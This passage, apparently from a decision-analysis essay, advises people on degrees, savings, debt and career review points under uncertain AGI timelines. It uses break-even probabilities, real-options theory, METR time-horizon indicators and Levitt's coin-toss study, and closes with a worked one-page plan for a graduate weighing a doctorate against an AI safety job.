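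Buck Shlegeris plans around a working assumption that AGI is four years away. A single figure is easier to use than a distribution, especially for a group that has to agree on deadlines, and it is probably good enough for choosing between a one-year project and a two-year one. It works badly for longer projects. Todd's probabilities imply a 53% chance that AGI will not have arrived within four years of January 2027. Anyone who took the four-year assumption literally would assign no value to a project that produces results in year five, even though it has a nearly even chance of doing so before AGI arrives.

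Ord thinks that society needs people preparing for each plausible date, but that no one person has to prepare for all of them. Someone who is well placed to achieve something now should do that, and someone with a rare chance to gain influence over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. If people prepare for different dates, as this requires, many of them will find they prepared for the wrong one. In the doctorate example, there is about a 52% chance that AGI will arrive before the graduate finishes. She would then feel foolish, but her choice would still have been reasonable given what she knew in January 2027. 80,000 Hours took the same view of its 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI, calling it a bet that might not succeed.

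### Choices that are costly if AGI comes late

People who don't want to work on AI still have to decide whether to train, how much to save and whether to finish a degree. The break-even formula applies to these decisions too. If acting as though AGI will come early gains G when it does and loses L when it doesn't, doing so is worthwhile only if the probability of early AGI is above L / (G + L).

| Action | Gain if fast | Loss otherwise | Probability of fast needed |
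|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a degree for a good job, with a right to return | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Leave the degree for good, for the same job | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Stop saving for retirement | 1 | 4 | 80% |

At 40%, pausing the degree makes sense but the other two actions don't, because actions that would lose more if AGI comes late require stronger evidence that it will come early.

Forecasts about particular jobs deserve the same caution. *What to do if you take AGI seriously* recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. A medical student who avoided radiology for that reason made an expensive mistake. According to the article, US employment of radiologists has risen since then, and they earn about $500,000 a year on average. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that speeds up this part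 makes them perhaps 20–30% more productive, and hospitals may then want more of them. This protects their jobs only while AI can't do the rest of their work.

### Training and degrees

For someone who works outside AI, the relevant date is when AI starts to lower the pay for their skill. That could be years before AGI, or years after it if employers adopt AI slowly. Whether long training is worthwhile depends on both dates, because the higher pay comes long after the costs. The dates matter little for training that pays for itself within a year or two.

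Todd advises people to start from what skills are worth today. He thinks it makes little sense to tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber instead, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. If office pay started at $90,000 and fell by 5% a year, while plumbing pay started at $60,000 and rose by 3%, the two would be equal after about five years, but the plumber would need around 11 years to catch up in total earnings. Such a student would do better to look for office work that is hard for AI, such as management or work that depends on social skills. Todd thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade for someone who was undecided between that and college, at least until robots improve.

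Dropping out of a degree is riskier, but some prominent people in AI recommend it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (2026) reports that Noam Brown advises promising students to join AI companies before they graduate, because people hired that way have performed exceptionally well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told technology interns that two years of college had been enough for him, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026). But Brown is describing students whom AI companies hired, and Altman left Stanford to found a company, so neither case is much evidence of how a student who leaves with no offer would fare.

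The job market also makes dropping out riskier. *Сэм Альтман советует студентам учиться 2 года вместо 4* (2026), a Russian report of Altman's talk, notes that technology companies are offering fewer summer internships and that a Swiss study found fewer vacancies for beginners as AI takes over junior tasks. A shortage of junior jobs lowers the value of a degree, but it probably hurts applicants without one even more. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 worries about this market. Under Todd's probabilities, a student who finishes in mid-2028 has about a 77% chance of graduating before AGI arrives, so there is little reason to give up a half-finished degree.

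College may also teach people to use AI well. In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, Krishnamurthi (2026) observes that AI has been most useful to people who already know a field deeply enough to notice its mistakes. He therefore thinks students should use college to gain that depth through long practice. As a computer science professor, he has an interest in students staying in college, just as Brown's employer has an interest in hiring them. His argument is strongest while AI still needs supervision and becomes much weaker after that.

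A student's choice of subject depends more on the date of AGI than the decision to finish a degree does. *College life with short AGI timelines* says that students usually expect a 40-year career, which justifies taking a broad range of difficult science courses. A shorter career weakens that reason. The writer, an international student, kept passing required classes anyway, because losing the degree would have made life much harder. Chouhan reports in *25-year-old AI investor advises his younger sisters to study the classics* that the investor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects AI to take over most office work. If he is right, the degree that pays best today loses much of its advantage and a student may as well choose a subject she loves, though she may earn less for decades if he is wrong.

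### Savings and debt

*Planning for an Uncertain Future* (Johnson, 2024) uses retirement saving as an example of common sense that a catastrophe or a radical change in society could overturn. The prospect that AI will kill us or make us rich is a reason to save less, but the risk of losing one's job to it is a reason to save more (section 4). Early AGI therefore doesn't clearly favour spending over saving. People would also need an ordinary pension in Todd's long scenario, which he gives a 30% chance.

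Savings that cover a few months' living expenses are useful in every scenario, because they let a worker retrain, move or leave a job quickly. The usefulness of money she can't withdraw until she is 65 depends far more on when AGI arrives, so if she wants to act on an early forecast, she could reduce her pension contributions somewhat before drawing on her emergency savings.

Taking out loans in the expectation that AGI will arrive soon is much riskier. A commenter on Jurkovic's post offered him a $10,000 bet on superintelligence and mentioned the argument that people with his views should take out bank loans instead. Jurkovic turned down the bet, partly because he wasn't sure what money would be worth after superintelligence. He also advises people who work on AI safety to avoid debt, since it could make them ineligible for a security clearance. For anyone else, the main problem is that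 they still have to repay the loan if AGI doesn't arrive.

Putting all of one's savings into AI companies is also a bet on when AGI will arrive. Forethought considers investment in the current leaders most valuable if AGI comes soon, because over a longer period their share prices may crash or rivals may overtake them. An investor who is right about AI can still lose heavily in the meantime. Chouhan reports that Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which invests in AI, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, though it was still up 88.5% for the year. Someone who invested at the start of July and needed the money for tuition at the end of September would have lost most of it.

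## How to set a review point for a career plan

The graduate in section 10 chose a five-year doctorate in January 2027 because she gave AGI by the end of 2029 a 40% chance, and the doctorate is the better choice below 50%. A year's evidence could easily carry her forecast past 50%. A review point is an arrangement, made in advance, for noticing when that happens and acting on it. It has four parts:

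- a date on which she will look at the evidence
- an indicator that anyone can check
- a threshold, which is the level of the indicator at which her forecast would cross the break-even probability
- an action for each possible result

Her indicator could be the 40-hour test from section 8, which an AI model passes if it has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027. In January 2028 she looks up METR's results. If any model has passed, she leaves for the job, and if not, she stays.

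A deadline differs from a review point because someone who resolves to leave academia by 2028 will leave whatever the evidence shows. Someone who only promises to follow AI progress has neither a date nor a threshold, so she can always decide to wait for the next model. Someone who reconsiders her career after every model launch will mostly be reacting to weak evidence, which people tend to overrate.

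Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who wrote a book about quitting, recommends something similar for any project a person may have to abandon. She calls the conditions for stopping "kill criteria", and according to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, the best ones contain a state and a date. Quotewise gives her formula as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." In a review point, the break-even probability determines the state to write down.

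### What the review is worth

The payoffs and test probabilities here are illustrative and come from sections 8 and 10. The test has a 53% chance of a pass, and her forecast would be above 50% after one result and below 50% after the other.

| Result | Chance | Probability of fast | Value of the job | Value of the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 53% | 60% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Miss | 47% | 17% | 5.8 | 8.5 |

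If she can switch without losing anything, she gets the better option in each row, and her expected value rises from 6.4 without a review to about 6.84. The whole gain of 0.44 comes from the first row, because after a miss she does what she would have done anyway.

After a pass, the job is ahead by 0.83 points, so leaving is worthwhile only if switching loses her less than that. The main loss is probably from the gap before she is useful in the new job. If AGI comes soon, the job produces 5 points in three years, or about 0.14 a month. Weighted by the 60% chance that AGI comes soon, each month of the gap loses her about 0.08 points, so leaving is worthwhile if the gap is shorter than about ten months. She can shorten the gap by applying for jobs before the review.

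These figures treat January 2028 as a repeat of the choice she faced a year earlier. A stricter calculation would count the year that passed without AGI, which lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 after a pass from 60% to 48%. But "soon" should then mean the three years after the review, and including 2030 adds 8 points. She would end up at 56% after a pass and 19% after a miss. The test can still change her decision, but leaving now pays only if it costs less than about 0.5. (She would also be a year closer to finishing the doctorate, which favours staying slightly.)

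### Starting with the choice that is easier to reverse

Economists call this kind of opportunity an option, meaning a right but not an obligation to act later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in their 1995 article *The options approach to capital investment*.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a widget factory for $800, which it can't recover. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gives an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives $386, because the firm avoids a loss if the price falls. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86, and a firm that built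 whenever the expected profit was positive would build too early.

The graduate's doctorate is like the factory, because half a doctorate is worth little, and the job is like waiting. She could take the job in January 2027 and start the doctorate a year later if the test ends in a miss. With free switching, this plan is worth 6.84, the same as starting with the doctorate. Without a review, the doctorate was worth 0.8 more than the job.

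The choice then depends on how much she would lose by switching. If she would lose 0.3 in either direction, starting with the job is worth 6.70 and starting with the doctorate is worth 6.68. But if her university won't hold her place and she might not get another, she might lose 1.0 by moving from the job to the doctorate. Starting with the job would then be worth only 6.37, so she should start with the doctorate. A graduate whose university lets her defer for a year might reasonably start with the job.

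Pindyck adds that waiting matters less when a firm has little time to delay or loses a lot by delaying. People who could do valuable work on AI safety this year are in that position, because Todd's probabilities imply a 16% chance that AGI arrives during the first year they wait.

### Tests that can't change the decision

A test can't help her decide if she would do the same thing after every result, however much she learns about AI from it. The table shows whether each test from section 8 could change what she does, using the same invented chances.

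| Result to look for by the end of 2027 | Probability of fast if it happens | Probability of fast if it doesn't | Gain from reviewing, with free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours | 60% | 17% | 0.44 |
| The same, for someone who thinks a pass is likely in every scenario | 45% | 28% | 0 |
| An AI company replaces nearly all its human researchers with AI | 93% | 38% | 0.15 |
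| A new model sets a record on a popular benchmark | 41% | 14% | 0 |

Because the forecaster in the second row stays below 50% after either result, she would remain in the doctorate regardless, so she needs another indicator.

The same test could help someone with a different break-even probability. A graduate who is 20% better suited to the job has a break-even of 36% (section 10), which lies between 45% and 28%. She would start with the job and consider the doctorate after a miss.

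Replacing the researchers would be decisive, but it has only about a 4% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so it works better as a trigger for an early review than as the main indicator. If it happens in June, she should review her plan then rather than wait until January.

### Choosing the date

The review should come after results that distinguish the scenarios and before commitments that are hard to undo. These aims conflict because waiting for clearer evidence leaves less time to act on it. The table projects METR's May 2026 result of 3.1 hours forward using the two doubling times from section 2.

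| End of | 80% horizon, doubling every 4 months | 80% horizon, doubling every 7 months | Time left if AGI arrives at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 29 hours | 11 hours | 30 months |
| December 2027 | 83 hours | 20 hours | 24 months |
| December 2028 | 670 hours | 67 hours | 12 months |

The end of 2027 is a reasonable compromise for the review date. In June 2027 the two trends differ by a factor of only 2.6, which an unusual model or a noisy measurement could hide. By December 2028 they differ tenfold, but the graduate would have lost half the time she had left at the end of 2027.

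Her commitments may require a different review date. If she has to accept three years of funding in July 2027, she should review before she signs, even though the evidence will be weaker. She would also need a lower threshold, since the horizon would probably be below 40 hours in June on either trend.

By January 2028 she will also know more about whether research suits her, if she has tried it. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives Duke's example of someone who wants a monkey to juggle on a pedestal. They should first find out whether they can train the monkey, since they already know they can build a pedestal. The hard part of a doctorate is original research. A student who spends her first year only on courses will reach the review without having tried it, so she should attempt a small project in the first few months.

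One review is rarely enough for a five-year plan. Duke advises people to redo the cost-benefit analysis at set intervals, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* In his interview with Qureshi, Todd similarly describes moving to whatever skills are most valuable at the time instead of looking for a permanent solution. A yearly review suits the graduate, but she can't reuse the 40-hour threshold in January 2029. Both trends in the table would have passed it by then, so she would learn almost nothing from a pass.

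### Different thresholds for leaving and returning

If the graduate used 50% as her threshold in both directions, and her forecast went from 48% to 52% and back, she would leave the doctorate and then try to return. Even the first switch would be a mistake, because at 52% the job is ahead by only 0.16, less than the 0.3 she would lose by leaving.

Each switch should pay for itself. At a probability p of the fast scenario, the job is ahead of the doctorate by 8p − 4. She should leave when this exceeds the cost of leaving, and return when the doctorate is ahead by more than the cost of returning:

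- leave the doctorate if p is above 50% + 0.3/8, or about 54%
- return to it if p is below 50% − 1.0/8, or about 37%

If her forecast is between 37% and 54%, she stays where she is. Two people with the same forecast and payoffs can therefore both be right to stay where they are, even if one is in a job and the other is in a doctorate.

Firms face the same problem when they enter and leave markets. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The price at which it should enter is higher than the price at which it should leave, and the gap is considerable even when entering and leaving cost little. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a more general analysis, finds that the gap tends to widen as these costs grow.

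Dixit's gap is wider than the simple formula implies, because a firm that waits may learn that moving would have been a mistake. This is a reason for the graduate to leave only when the probability is somewhat above 54%. But waiting also hurts her more than it hurts a typical firm, since AGI may arrive in the meantime. A margin of a few points is probably enough, and her estimates of the payoffs are too rough to justify a more exact one.

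### When an indicator stops being measurable

An indicator can fail before the review date. METR's time horizon nearly did in 2026 (section 2), and the 40-hour test may be hard to run even with METR's newer suite of longer tasks. The Mythos preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours will have a 50% horizon of at least 200 hours, or more than a month of work. To measure that properly, METR would need many tasks that take a person several weeks.

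The graduate should decide in advance how to read an incomplete result. If METR reports that a model's 80% horizon is at least 50 hours, that counts as a pass. If METR can say only that it is at least 25 hours, the result is neither a pass nor a miss, and she should check a second indicator.

A good substitute's result is about as likely in each scenario as the result it replaces. She might choose the Remote Labor Index (section 4), on which the best score in July 2026 was 15.8%, and set the threshold at 50%. She should specify that people, rather than the index's lenient AI judge, grade the work.

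If neither indicator gives a usable result, she shouldn't count that as a miss. She then revises her forecast only to account for the year that has passed without AGI, and she stays in the doctorate.

If the leading companies deliberately stop training for six months, a miss is likely even if AI could have kept improving quickly. The simplest rule is to extend the test by the length of the pause. She would then stay in the doctorate longer before deciding, which is reasonable because the pause has probably delayed AGI too.

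### Carrying out the decision

People often stay after their own criteria for leaving have been met. According to Coaching for Leaders, Duke thinks people tend to quit too late once they have invested a lot, and too early when things are going well. She therefore wants people to choose their criteria before their emotions are involved. By January 2028 the graduate will have friends in her department and a half-finished project, and she may be tempted to reinterpret a 42-hour horizon as a near miss.

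The best evidence on whether people are too reluctant to make large changes comes from an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, reported in *Heads or Tails* (2016). In 2013 he set up a website where people who couldn't make a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant leaving things as they were. He recorded 22,511 usable tosses over about a year and surveyed people again after two and six months.

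On important decisions, getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change. Because heads and tails were assigned by chance, Levitt could estimate how changing affected the happiness of people whose choice depended on the coin toss. He divided the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had changed.

| Decision | Estimated gain in happiness after six months, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Standard error |
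|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Quitting a job | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Going back to school | 0.0 | 1.3 |

After two months, the gain for important decisions was smaller and not statistically significant. If undecided people judged their options correctly, they should on average have been equally happy either way, so Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), reports that people assigned to change by the coin toss were also more satisfied with their decisions.

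The estimates are imprecise. The estimate for quitting a job is compatible with anything from under 1 point to nearly 10, and the estimate for going back to school is compatible with a gain or a loss of about 2.5 points. The participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, who were undecided and willing to consult a coin. Only 8,159 surveys came back after six months. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, and Levitt thinks this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour.

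The experiment also measured happiness, while the graduate's payoffs measure how much good she does, so it gives her no reason to lower her threshold for leaving. But it does suggest that if she crosses the threshold and still feels torn, her reluctance is only weak evidence for staying.

Deciding in advance doesn't guarantee that she will act. Some participants had said before the toss that they were certain to make a change, but even when the coin came up for change, only about 80% of them had made it two months later.

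Duke suggests asking for help from someone who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings. Levitt's data offer only slight support for this. Some of his participants had named a friend or relative whom he could also survey. On minor decisions, the coin changed the behaviour of 44% of those who had named someone and 31% of those who hadn't, but on important decisions the figures were 12% and 11%. Participants chose whether to name someone, so the comparison can't show whether doing so would help the graduate. Having a job offer in hand on the review date would probably help her more.

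### If the evidence stays unclear

Ord expects the uncertainty about AGI to last until AI is already transforming the world (section 7). The graduate may therefore reach January 2028 knowing little more than she does now, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for her to switch.

She doesn't need clear evidence, though. A pass would leave her at about 60%, which is enough to change her decision even though she would still be very unsure when AGI will arrive. The publisher's description of *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, likewise refers to waiting for "better (but never complete) information". If the evidence leaves her near the threshold, a wrong choice does little harm. If she learns nothing, she follows the plan that looked best at the start and has lost only the time she spent on the review.

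The worry is justified in two cases. The first is that AGI arrives before the 2028 review, which has about a 16% chance under Todd's probabilities. The review can't help in that case, so she has to allow for it when she makes the first choice. She did this by giving the doctorate a value of only 1 in the fast scenario.

The other is that switching takes too long. Suppose the graduate needed a year of retraining before she could do the job. If AGI came within three years of the review, she would get two years of useful work instead of three. After a pass, leaving would then be worth 4.4 and staying 4.6, so she would stay whatever the test result, and the review would be worthless. Someone in this position should decide now, using her present forecast, or do part of the retraining on some evenings during the doctorate so that she can switch in time.

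### A completed example

The graduate can fit the whole plan on one page, which she fills in before she starts the doctorate. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | What she writes in January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Decision | I'm starting the five-year doctorate. The alternative is a job in AI safety. |
| Forecast | 40% for AGI by the end of 2029. |
| Break-even probability | 50%. I leave the doctorate above 54%. Once I've left, I return only below 37%. |
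| Review date | 31 January 2028. This gives METR a month to publish results for models released in 2027, and I don't have to accept my next funding until March. |
| Indicator and threshold | METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours, on its current tasks, for a model released by 31 December 2027. |
| Preparation | I try a small research project by June 2027. I apply for three jobs in November, so that I have an offer or know that I can't get one. |
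| If a model passes | My forecast rises to 56–60%. I accept the best relevant offer and leave by the end of March. If I have no offer, I stay and keep applying until June. |
| If no model passes | My forecast falls to 17–19%. I stay and stop thinking about leaving until the next review. |
| If METR can't measure it | I count a lower bound of 40 hours or more as a pass. Otherwise I check whether an agent completes 50% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, as graded by people. If there is no usable result there either, I stay, unless the research project has shown that the work doesn't suit me. |
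| If companies pause training | I extend the test and the review by the length of the pause. |
| Early review | I review within two weeks if an AI company replaces nearly all its human researchers with AI. I ignore other news until January. |
| Witness | My sister has a copy and will phone me on the review date. |
| Next review | January 2029, with a new threshold that I set at this review. |
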